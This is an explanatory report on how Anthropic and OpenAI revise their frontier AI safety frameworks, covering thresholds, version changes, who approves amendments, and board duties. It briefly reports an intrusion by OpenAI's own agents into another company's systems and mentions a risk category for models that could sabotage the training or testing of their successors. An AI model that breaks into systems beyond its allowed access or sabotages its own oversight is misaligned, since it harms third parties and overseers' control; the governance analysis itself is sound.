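# Standing bodies that revise an AI developer's safety framework while keeping its original purpose

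## What is a developer's safety framework, and who can change it now?

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer publishes its own rules for severe risks from its most capable models. The developer names the abilities that would make a model dangerous, explains how it will test for them, and promises certain protections before it releases such a model or, in some cases, trains it further. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that have published one, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first framework that September, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in December.

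Developers often rewrite their safety frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached its ninth version in July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is that company's fourth text since May 2024. Some rewriting is unavoidable because models keep acquiring abilities that developers did not foresee. But a company can also abandon a promise through a series of small revisions, perhaps without noticing. A permanent group with a formal part in changing the framework (a "revision body") might be able to make the necessary changes and stop the damaging ones. The scope for such a body depends on what a framework contains and who can already change it.

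### One threshold and its safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). For each, it sets two capability thresholds, High and the more serious Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry when it can give "novices", people with only a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI compares that help with what the same people could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, so a model doesn't reach High by repeating what a search engine would have found then.

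Nobody can safely observe the event itself, so OpenAI measures stand-ins for it. Its tests cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea through acquiring materials to release, and include practical skills such as troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, since an attacker might get around the refusals. For each automated test, they set in advance a score which suggests that the model may have crossed the threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for slower, more expensive evidence, such as probing by human experts or a laboratory study.

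If the model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI must meet a set standard of security, partly to prevent theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could run). It must also have safeguards against misuse before release. Staff then have to argue in a written report that the safeguards are good enough. They can argue that users will not be able to get the harmful help from the model, that monitoring will catch misuse before it reaches an unacceptable scale, or that only trustworthy people will get access, and they may combine these arguments. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation based on the report, and OpenAI's leadership makes the decision.

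### Four layers

It helps to pull four things apart here, although neither OpenAI nor Anthropic divides its text in quite this way.

The purpose is the aim the founders gave the company or the framework. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Its Preparedness Framework has the narrower aim, under that mission, of preventing severe harm from new capabilities. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

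Commitments are promises about the company's own conduct. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model above the High threshold until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risk. Anthropic's original commitment went further. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes it, the company undertook to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. (GovAI is a research organisation that studies AI governance.)

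Thresholds and safeguards make a commitment specific. Without the definition of a novice, the 2021 baseline and the required protections, a promise to minimise risk "sufficiently" would not require anyone to do anything in particular. Finally, methods of measurement are the tests, passing scores and schedules staff use to find out whether a model has reached a threshold and whether a safeguard works.

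Separating the layers matters because a change to one can undo another without changing its wording. Suppose OpenAI kept its mission, its promise and its definition of High, but raised the score at which a test signals danger. It might then release a model without the safeguards it would have required last year. But when a better test appears, staff may have to abandon the old one to keep the promise. So the layer at which a change is made doesn't by itself determine whether the change is minor or a betrayal.

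Checking each change against the framework's purpose is probably not enough on its own to settle such cases, because purposes are broad and a company can nearly always cite them. Anthropic appeals to its framework's purpose to defend its retreat from unconditional commitments. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. This may be right, but it means that a company can drop a commitment in the name of the purpose it served, and somebody has to judge whether the argument is good.

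### Why new capabilities force changes

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI encountered a gap in its safety framework. The April 2025 framework lists no safeguards for models that reach its Critical thresholds. In all three areas, it requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote at the time that it had no model at that level and expected to update the framework before it did.

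On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, meaning roughly that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human guidance. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described OpenAI's response to this and to a separate security incident. The company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, moved risky work into stronger isolation, and extended its monitoring, using roughly a fifth as much computing power as the monitored work itself. OpenAI also said that it needed a broader approach than the current framework offered and would revise the framework. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, the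 first model it had classified at that level. OpenAI appears not to have published a third version of the framework by early October.

This does not show that OpenAI broke its rule, which requires the company to specify safeguards but not to record them in any particular place. Still, the expected update did not come first. OpenAI was working out the protections for its most dangerous class of model when it already had a candidate for that class, which is a particularly bad time to draft them.

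Tests can also become less useful as models improve. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reported in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But it conceded that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than the company would like. The threshold had not changed, but the model had come close enough to it that the old ways of checking whether it had crossed no longer worked well.

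### Rigidity and drift

Over time, a framework can fail by becoming rigid, keeping rules after the reasons for them no longer apply, or by drifting, gradually losing its purpose through changes that may each look reasonable.

Anthropic's first year under its safety policy is a fairly clear example of rigidity. The September 2023 policy required a full round of tests every three months. When Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in October 2024, it found that it had finished the latest round three days late, and explained that the delay had allowed better testing. The policy also required a sixfold safety buffer between the models being tested and the danger threshold. In one domain, Anthropic did not design its tests to establish that buffer, because its techniques could not predict one with any confidence. Requiring a measurement that nobody can make does not protect anyone, and staff who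 have to break such a rule learn that breaking rules is normal.

Anthropic itself found the breaches, judged that they posed minimal risk, concluded that its policy needed more flexibility, and extended the interval between tests to six months. Its explanation, that the short interval had pushed teams to test frequently at the expense of thoroughness, is plausible. But a company would write more or less the same thing if the interval had merely become a nuisance. An outside reader has little evidence for deciding which was the real reason, and there is no reason to think that the people involved could always tell either.

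A company that writes its own safety framework is badly placed to judge amendments to it, even when it acts in good faith. The company is constrained by the current rules, and it holds most of the evidence. Pressure to loosen a threshold also comes at a bad time, when a model is near it. But the people who ran the quarterly tests were the ones who knew the tests were hurried, and an outsider suspicious of the company might have defended the three-month interval for years. A revision body therefore needs insiders' knowledge without their stake in the outcome, which is hard to arrange.

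Both companies' texts include some protection against drift. Anthropic keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for improving its protections, and promises to "strive to avoid" lowering those goals simply because it cannot reach them. It admits that this work can conflict with its immediate commercial priorities. But the promise depends on Anthropic's motive for lowering a goal, which outsiders cannot see, and it covers the Roadmap rather than the policy. The nearest equivalent for the policy is a commitment about one set of existing safeguards, which Anthropic says it will keep equally robust or strengthen.

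OpenAI may relax its safety requirements in a capability area if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capabilities in that area and no comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are sensible protection against one large relaxation, but they seem weaker against a series of small ones, because OpenAI is compared with whatever the rival does next and is itself the judge of how much the risk has grown.

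### Who can change the text

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the company's safety framework. The board of directors approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of the directors. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a change log.

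Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is a staff member who proposes updates to the policy, approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, oversees the policy's implementation and resources, receives reports of violations, and interprets the policy where it is unclear. The same person therefore applies the rules, decides what they mean and drafts their replacements. The officer probably knows better than anyone else where the rules are hard to apply, but also has the most to gain from making them easier. Anthropic has partly guarded against this conflict of interest by requiring that any staff report about the officer's own conduct go to at least one board member.

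The Trust oddly has less say over changes to the policy than over some decisions made under it. Anthropic regularly publishes Risk Reports, which set out the dangers of its models and its reasons for going ahead. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. To change the policy, the board only has to consult the Trust. As the policy is written, the board could therefore remove the requirement for the Trust's approval after only consulting the Trust, though nothing suggests that anyone intends this.

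After the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic used this procedure to issue four more versions by 8 July, at intervals of four to just over six weeks. It does not have to give advance notice or invite comment, and the same procedure covers a corrected typing error and a new threshold. The company decides whether a change is substantive, and it has not always described changes consistently. On its website, Anthropic described version 3.1 as two minor updates that did not significantly change the substance. In the policy's change log, it gave the same overall verdict but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold for automated research. The difference is small, but it shows how much readers rely on Anthropic's own description, particularly because the website offers marked-up comparisons for several of the small revisions and none for the February rewrite.

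OpenAI has two frameworks, each with a different process for making changes. For the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, then the chief executive or a designee decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review management's decisions, and the board may reverse them. OpenAI does not specify who may propose a change. It commits to reviewing the framework at least once a year but not to publishing the outcome, so a year without a new version could mean that the review found nothing to change or that no review took place.

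The Safety Advisory Group is more involved in revising the framework than any other group at OpenAI. It oversees the framework's design and application, approves the threat models (accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm) behind the thresholds, and assesses models before launch. It has little independence from OpenAI's leadership, which appoints its members to renewable one-year terms and also appoints its chair, who makes any final decision on the group's behalf. Leadership may also act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster" under the framework.

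The second text, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dates from May 2026 and is meant to meet Californian and European legal requirements. Proposed changes can come from the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership. The legal department runs the process and determines which updates the framework needs. Material updates go "for oversight" to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. The section describing this, "Update and approval process", does not say who approves updates.

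| Framework | Who proposes | Who advises or oversees | Who approves | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Long-Term Benefit Trust (consultation) | Board of directors | New text on or before its effective date; change log of differences |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Not specified | Safety Advisory Group recommends; Safety and Security Committee can review | Chief executive or a designated person; the board may reverse | No stated rule; version 2 includes a change log |
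| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Safety Advisory Group, five named officers, executive leadership | Legal department runs the process; two boards or committees see material updates | Not specified | Material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days of the update |

Of these procedures, only Anthropic's requires a board to agree before the text changes. OpenAI's newer framework is the only one that explicitly requires the developer to publish its reasons, but it allows up to a month after the change to do so and does not define a "material" update.

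The two OpenAI routes also overlap, because the Preparedness Framework's definition of High in biology and chemistry reappears almost word for word in the Frontier Governance Framework as "Tier 2". OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach when it published the newer document. Even so, the chief executive could redefine "novice" in one document while the legal department kept the old definition in the other. Having to explain the mismatch might discourage such a change, but the mismatch might just as easily cause confusion.

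### Is there a body for revision alone?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a permanent body whose only task is to revise its framework. Anthropic gives the work to an officer with many other duties and to its board, which also runs the company. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group comes closer. It is a standing group that must consider every proposed change to the Preparedness Framework, but it also assesses launches. In the 2023 trial version, OpenAI assigned the framework's "maintenance" to its Preparedness team, which was also responsible for research, evaluations, monitoring and forecasting.

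The finding covers only Anthropic and OpenAI, whose texts are no evidence of how the other ten developers on METR's list change their frameworks. Google DeepMind added a section on governance to its framework in April 2026. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls that section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. This is some evidence, though not proof, that Google DeepMind has no strong revision body.

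A body with authority only over the framework's text would miss many changes to how the framework is applied. Anthropic's first policy specified tests in advance. In 2024 the company replaced them with a general duty to show that a model is far enough from a threshold, partly because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Staff can now change a test without amending the policy. The policy also has no approval step for changes to the Roadmap, although Anthropic must discuss them in its Risk Reports. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a doubtful case falls under the Preparedness Framework, and the company may depart from the framework's detailed lists of safeguards, which are only illustrations. OpenAI introduced protections for Astra in August 2026 without changing the published framework, so a body that voted only on proposed amendments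 would not have reviewed them.

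## What have revisions changed since 2023?

Anthropic has published nine versions of its safety framework since September 2023 and OpenAI only two, so most of the evidence about formal revision comes from one company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and appears to be the latest text, ends with a changelog that goes back to the first version. The table below sorts the main changes by layer and direction, and adds some that GovAI describes. The directions are judgments, and Anthropic would contest several of them. Rules about who sees or checks the company's reasoning fit none of the four layers, so the table lists them as "oversight". AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, are Anthropic's numbered sets of protections, and ASL-3 is the set it now maintains.

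| Version | Change | Layer | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A general case for safety replaces tests fixed in advance | Measurement | Disputed |
| 2.0 | Full assessments every six months instead of every three | Measurement | Looser |
| 2.0 | "ASL" refers only to safeguards, no longer to models as well | Safeguards | Neutral |
| 2.0 | Self-replication no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically | Thresholds | Looser |
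| 2.0 | New threshold for advancing AI research | Thresholds | Stricter |
| 2.0 | Wider exemption if another developer is careless | Commitments | Looser |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Thresholds | Stricter |
| 2.1 | End of the promise to define the next level's tests ahead of time | Commitments | Looser |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop certain insiders | Safeguards | Looser |
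| 3.0, February 2026 | End of the undertaking to pause; company plans now separate from industry-wide recommendations | Commitments | Disputed |
| 3.0 | New Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmap | Oversight | Stricter |
| 3.1, April 2026 | More precise meaning for a "doubling" of AI progress | Thresholds | Disputed |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Trust can request external reviews and approves the reviewers | Oversight | Stricter |
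| 3.3, May 2026 | New wording for the threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons | Thresholds | Unclear |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Research threshold requires AI progress to speed up overall | Thresholds | Looser |
| 3.4 | Unredacted Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff | Oversight | Looser |
| 3.4 | Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted a public report | Oversight | Stricter |

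Over three years, Anthropic has come to promise less about what it will do and more about what it will disclose. Counting the rows would be misleading, though, because the end of its commitment to pause probably matters more than most of the other changes combined.

### From fixed tests to arguments

It is hard to say whether the change from fixed tests to a general case for safety made the policy stricter or looser. Anthropic argued that tests chosen in advance could miss new dangers or be triggered well below the level of real concern. It had some experience with such tests, as its review of the policy's first year found that staff had already replaced the placeholder tests of autonomy with ones they thought better, although on one reading the policy required an amendment first.

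Outsiders can't check an argument that the company both writes and accepts the way they can compare a score with a published pass mark. The review also found that some tests had lacked basic elicitation (drawing out what a model can do), such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In the revision that followed, Anthropic replaced a requirement to spend 1% of computing power on elicitation with a general duty to match the effort expected of attackers. That duty may well be more demanding on paper, but it is also less specific, which is a little odd as a response to tests that had missed the basics.

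Anthropic's decision to downgrade the self-replication threshold is easier to defend. Under the first policy, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help triggered stronger safeguards. By 2024 Anthropic thought that this ability, at the level it had first described, didn't call for ASL-3, and it turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that prompts further testing. It explained that it had originally wanted to have some threshold in place while it worked out where the danger lay. At least one of the original thresholds was therefore a guess, so a change to the 2023 text doesn't necessarily abandon a principle.

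Two other changes from this period got less attention than they deserved. The first version of Anthropic's policy let the company loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. As GovAI notes, version 2.0 widened this to cover any developer on track to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic did not list this among the "most notable" changes in its changelog. In March 2025, with version 2.1, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. It said that thresholds don't naturally group into levels, and promised instead to reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The changelog records both the dropped commitment and the new promise, but on its website Anthropic mentioned only the promise and described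 the revision as minor.

Version 2.2, two months later, altered a footnote. The ASL-3 security standard had always excluded "highly sophisticated" insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. It reasoned that the weapons threat behind ASL-3 involves large numbers of people getting hold of an unguarded model, and that they are more likely to do so by finding a jailbreak (a way of getting round the model's refusals) than through theft. It also reasoned that few employees could steal a model. One could object that a single thief who published the weights would give everybody an unguarded model at once. The timing is awkward too, since Anthropic first put ASL-3 into force eight days later, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic may have weakened the standard because it was about to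 miss it, or it may have read the standard carefully because it was about to apply it.

### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3.0 removed that sentence in February 2026. The current version's introduction describes a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks and ensuring that the benefits of Anthropic's models exceed their costs for the world as a whole. Keeping risk below an acceptable level and weighing benefits against costs are different aims, so the rewrite changed the policy's statement of purpose as well as its commitments. The changelog covers the rewrite in only two sentences and a link to a blog post.

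The new policy sets out its measures in a table with two columns, one for what Anthropic plans to do itself and one for what it recommends to the whole industry. For models that can dramatically accelerate research, it recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at RAND Security Level 4, a standard meant to stop states from stealing model weights, and controls that would hold even against a malicious chief executive. Anthropic itself plans ambitious research projects on security, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and published reports. It hopes to match the industry recommendations but says it cannot commit to doing so alone.

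Anthropic also stopped specifying protections for levels beyond the next one, a practice it now considered "overly rigid". It added a category for models that could sabotage the training or testing of their successors, and dropped nuclear and radiological risks. It also removed references to cyber operations without explanation, though the old policy had listed them only as a capability under assessment. Six months later, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical for cyber operations.

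Anthropic argues that a lone pause could leave the world less safe. If the most careful of several similar companies stops, its rivals' models will keep improving, so the danger to the public may hardly fall. The careful company would also lose its place at the frontier, and with it the ability to study the strongest models and to show by example that protections are practical. On this view, anyone who cared about the purpose of the promise to pause would have to give up the promise.

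The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to find that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had would have meant very expensive protections or a pause. Some protections may also be unachievable. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, maintains that RAND's Security Level 5 is not currently possible. In remarks quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic said it had hoped such policies would become industry standards or inform laws, but that only parts of this had worked out. Other developers wrote frameworks, and California and New York passed laws, but developers never agreed on how dangerous particular models were, and governments acted slowly.

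Critics have mostly objected to the broken promise, and some accept much of the reasoning behind the change. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes as thezvi, argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on Anthropic's earlier commitments, and that abandoning them would make it harder for companies and governments to trust each other and coordinate in future. He thanked Anthropic for admitting the change in advance, but thought the admission did not make up for breaking the commitments. He also pointed out that Karnofsky had not been at Anthropic when it made them. In a companion post on the new text, thezvi called it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because the company can alter it at any time and little in it seems likely to be binding. His strongest criticism is that if the industry column describes what safety requires, a company that does less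 than that is, by its own account, not doing enough.

GovAI's researchers Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund were rather negative about the new policy at first but became more positive. They worried mainly that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, a release without adequate protections would have caused a scandal, and a pause would have been a public signal that the danger was serious. A report in which Anthropic acknowledges high risk while justifying a release will not have the same effect. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new disclosures. They thought Anthropic could have bound itself more tightly with little downside, for example by promising minimum spending on its safety goals or requiring board approval before it deployed models above a certain capability.

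Comparing Anthropic's three options persuaded Williams and Freund. Anthropic could have kept the promise and honoured it, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exemption that applied when rivals were careless, which would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could say openly that it would not pause alone, and offer more information in return. Williams and Freund preferred the last option. They particularly valued the Risk Reports because these cover models used only inside the company, and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any protection already in place.

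The comparison is fair, but it omits a reversal in the burden of proof. As GovAI itself observes, Anthropic used to start from strong protections and could lower them if others were careless, while it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do so or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic would previously have had to show that a dangerous competitor existed before it relaxed anything, whereas now somebody has to show that competitors are safe or far behind before the stronger duty applies. Anthropic says the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". The collective-action argument is a good reason to have an exemption, but a much weaker reason to make the exemption the starting point before anyone has needed it.

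### A threshold that kept moving

Five of Anthropic's eight revisions affected the threshold for automated AI research. Version 2.0 introduced it, and version 2.1 split it into a lower level, for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and a higher one, for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic admitted that it had trouble ruling out the lower level. Version 3.0 dropped that level and kept the higher one, defined as compressing two years of earlier AI progress into one. It also removed the requirement to write a full case explaining how Anthropic had dealt with the risks at the lower level, although Anthropic had by then published a report on sabotage risks that covered some of the same material.

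In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that the doubling refers to aggregate progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. Researchers working twice as fast would not necessarily produce a gain close to that, since the supply of computing power might not grow any faster.

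Version 3.4 addressed the case in which AI tools offset a slowdown that would otherwise have occurred, keeping the overall pace of progress steady. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed in this case, even though the tools may be speeding up research dramatically compared with a world without them. It argues that a steady trend gives reason to expect more of the same, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. It admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

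A November review by METR complicates the suspicion, reasonable until the summer, that Anthropic was changing its thresholds as its models approached them. METR had examined Anthropic's internal data at the company's invitation. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, a week after version 3.4 took effect, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Its researcher Ajeya Cotra, whom thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought that the threshold of dramatic acceleration already appeared to have been crossed.

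On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on its current models. The policy allows this because it applies where Anthropic will "observe or expect" a doubling. The successive redefinitions therefore did not prevent the declaration, which is evidence against the most cynical reading of them, though they may have delayed it by some months. Anthropic had conceded in an earlier filing that it had not always recognised an acceleration straight away, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

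The declaration also showed that the text is unclear about when outside review is required. Anthropic must obtain one for any Risk Report that is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. But a day before the filing, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not cross the threshold, though it called that judgment uncertain. It is unclear whether the review requirement applies yet if the company has met the threshold but none of its models has.

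Anthropic's conduct that month was in some ways stricter than its policy, since it paused some work nine months after giving up the undertaking to pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 30 November, argued that the risks depend heavily on the choices of those who build AI. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve its successors. Amodei presented the training delay as a voluntary step and not a response to an incident. The 14-day wait was much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he had recommended for developers in general. Mowshowitz had complained about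 the same gap between recommendation and practice in the spring.

### Who gets to check

GovAI had complained that Anthropic would set its own goals and judge its own progress, with outside review only in rare cases. Version 3.2, in late April, partly addressed this complaint. It let the Long-Term Benefit Trust call for an external review of all or part of any Risk Report and approve the reviewers, and it required Anthropic to brief the Trust regularly. Reviewing organisations must have no financial interest in Anthropic. These changes strengthen oversight, although a decision can still go ahead despite a critical review.

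Version 3.4 loosened one rule about Risk Reports and tightened another. Under the earlier text, all staff with regular clearance could read the unredacted reports. Now at least 200 employees must receive them, and the others get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some material is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company, which is plausible for details that a spy would want. But the policy relies on employees who have seen the full report to object if the public version hides too much, and the minimum of 200 will not rise as the company grows. The same revision requires Anthropic to disclose its redactions. Anthropic says its previous report already did this, so the stricter rule made an existing practice mandatory.

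Anthropic redacted some of the findings in METR's review that had most informed METR's conclusions. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

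The early record of the Roadmap is more encouraging. In February, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match everything outsiders found through its bug bounty, which pays people to report flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached the goal in October, nearly three months early, after comparing its automated system with bounties run over the spring and summer. Anthropic grades its own work, but readers can still see the goal's original wording and target date on a public page.

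### OpenAI's single revision

OpenAI published a trial Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it once, in April 2025. The trial version tracked four kinds of risk, graded from low to critical. The new version kept only the High and Critical levels and stopped tracking persuasion, which OpenAI said it would handle through other policies. It also narrowed the category for autonomous models to AI self-improvement. These changes reduced the framework's scope, but the required reports on safeguards became more definite.

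OpenAI then did not change the published text for sixteen months, despite its commitment to review the framework every year. On 18 August 2026, it announced a rewrite, prompted partly by Astra. The announcement followed an intrusion by OpenAI's own agents into another company's systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical classification and set out the required safeguards in the same announcement. There was also some doubt about who was responsible for the framework. The *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

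The new framework, which would be the third version, does not seem to have come out by late November. Three months after announcing the rewrite, OpenAI published a long account of its current practice. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and public release), with a safety review that a model must pass to move from one to the next. OpenAI now prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and demands stronger evidence during training that a model behaves as intended. It considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and it has held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra, to allow more time to meet its standards.

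These rules are considerably stricter than anything OpenAI had put in place before the summer, and more detailed about training. But it is unclear whether they are commitments or descriptions of current practice. They appear in a blog post, which has no version number or amendment procedure, and OpenAI says only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. If the company dropped one of these practices next year, an outsider would struggle to tell whether it had broken a promise.

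### Telling drift from rigidity

Rigidity is the easier of the two problems to diagnose, because staff tend to break or work around a rule that no longer serves its purpose. Anthropic's unmeasurable safety buffer and its placeholder tests are both examples. OpenAI's unfinished section on Critical models is an example of a different kind. It probably stayed unfinished because nobody had the job of noticing that time was running out, rather than because anyone defended the old text.

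The best candidates for drift are two sequences of changes in Anthropic's policy. The exemption for cases involving reckless rivals began in 2023 as a provision for extreme emergencies, grew in 2024 to cover rivals with weaker protections, and by 2026 had become the policy's starting assumption. Anthropic also promised at first to define each level's tests before reaching that level. It dropped the promise in a revision it called minor, and a year later stopped specifying protections for more distant levels at all. Each change was modest compared with the previous version and had a decent reason. Only a comparison with the 2023 text shows how far the commitments moved, so a revision body would need to make that comparison every time.

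Even so, these sequences show that commitments eroded, but they don't show that the purpose was lost. If Anthropic is right about what happens when one careful company stops, it kept the founders' aim and dropped only a bad method. If it is wrong, or acted too early, it gave up the policy's strongest protection to avoid a danger that had not appeared. This can't be settled from the policy's wording, because the disagreement is about how competitors and governments would react to a pause.

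The evidence missing for the narrower changes is more ordinary: who asked for each change and what the company then expected its next model to do. For version 2.2, it would also help to know whether Anthropic's security staff had already concluded that they could not meet the old wording when they drafted the new one.

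## Can a company's board revise the rules and protect the purpose?

Directors can ask who requested a change to the safety framework and what the company expected its next model to do, which outsiders rarely learn. The chief executive answers to them, and they can see test results that the public never will. They can also adopt a policy and dismiss an executive who ignores it. An advisory council or an outside reviewer would need someone else to grant it each of these powers. If a revision body needs an insider's knowledge and the power to enforce its decisions, the board or one of its committees is the obvious candidate.

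But a board also runs a business. Its ability to protect a framework's purpose depends partly on whose interests it is legally required to serve, and on who can complain when it serves the wrong ones.

### What directors owe, and who can sue

Directors of an ordinary company in Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. In practice they have considerable discretion, because courts rarely second-guess a decision that informed directors made in good faith and without a personal stake. A board can therefore adopt an expensive safety rule if it believes the rule will pay in the long run, perhaps by preventing a disaster that would ruin the company. Its legal position is weaker if it admits that the rule will cost shareholders money and adopts it to benefit people outside the company. This is a problem because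 unprofitable safety rules are the ones that most need protecting.

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a form that Delaware offers to companies with a social aim. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. The statute does not set how much weight each gets. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*, by a nonprofit scholar, points out that the board itself decides this.

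Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that only shareholders can sue if the board weighs these interests badly. (Not For Private Gain is a group of legal advocates and former OpenAI staff who campaigned against the restructuring.) The shareholders who sue must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, so 2% came to about $17 billion. Shareholders with that much invested seldom sue a company for favoring its investors too much.

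Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that he knew of no way for the public to enforce the company's public benefit mission in court. He called the legal form "a flexibility, not a mandate". So when the board revises a safety framework, it can keep or drop a costly safeguard with little fear of a lawsuit.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023, OpenAI's directors had even more freedom. A nonprofit board controlled the company and had no duty to increase investors' profits. That November it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had lost its confidence. He returned to the job five days later. TIME attributes the reversal to pressure from Microsoft (OpenAI's main investor), venture capitalists, and staff who held valuable equity. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted to dismiss him, left the board.

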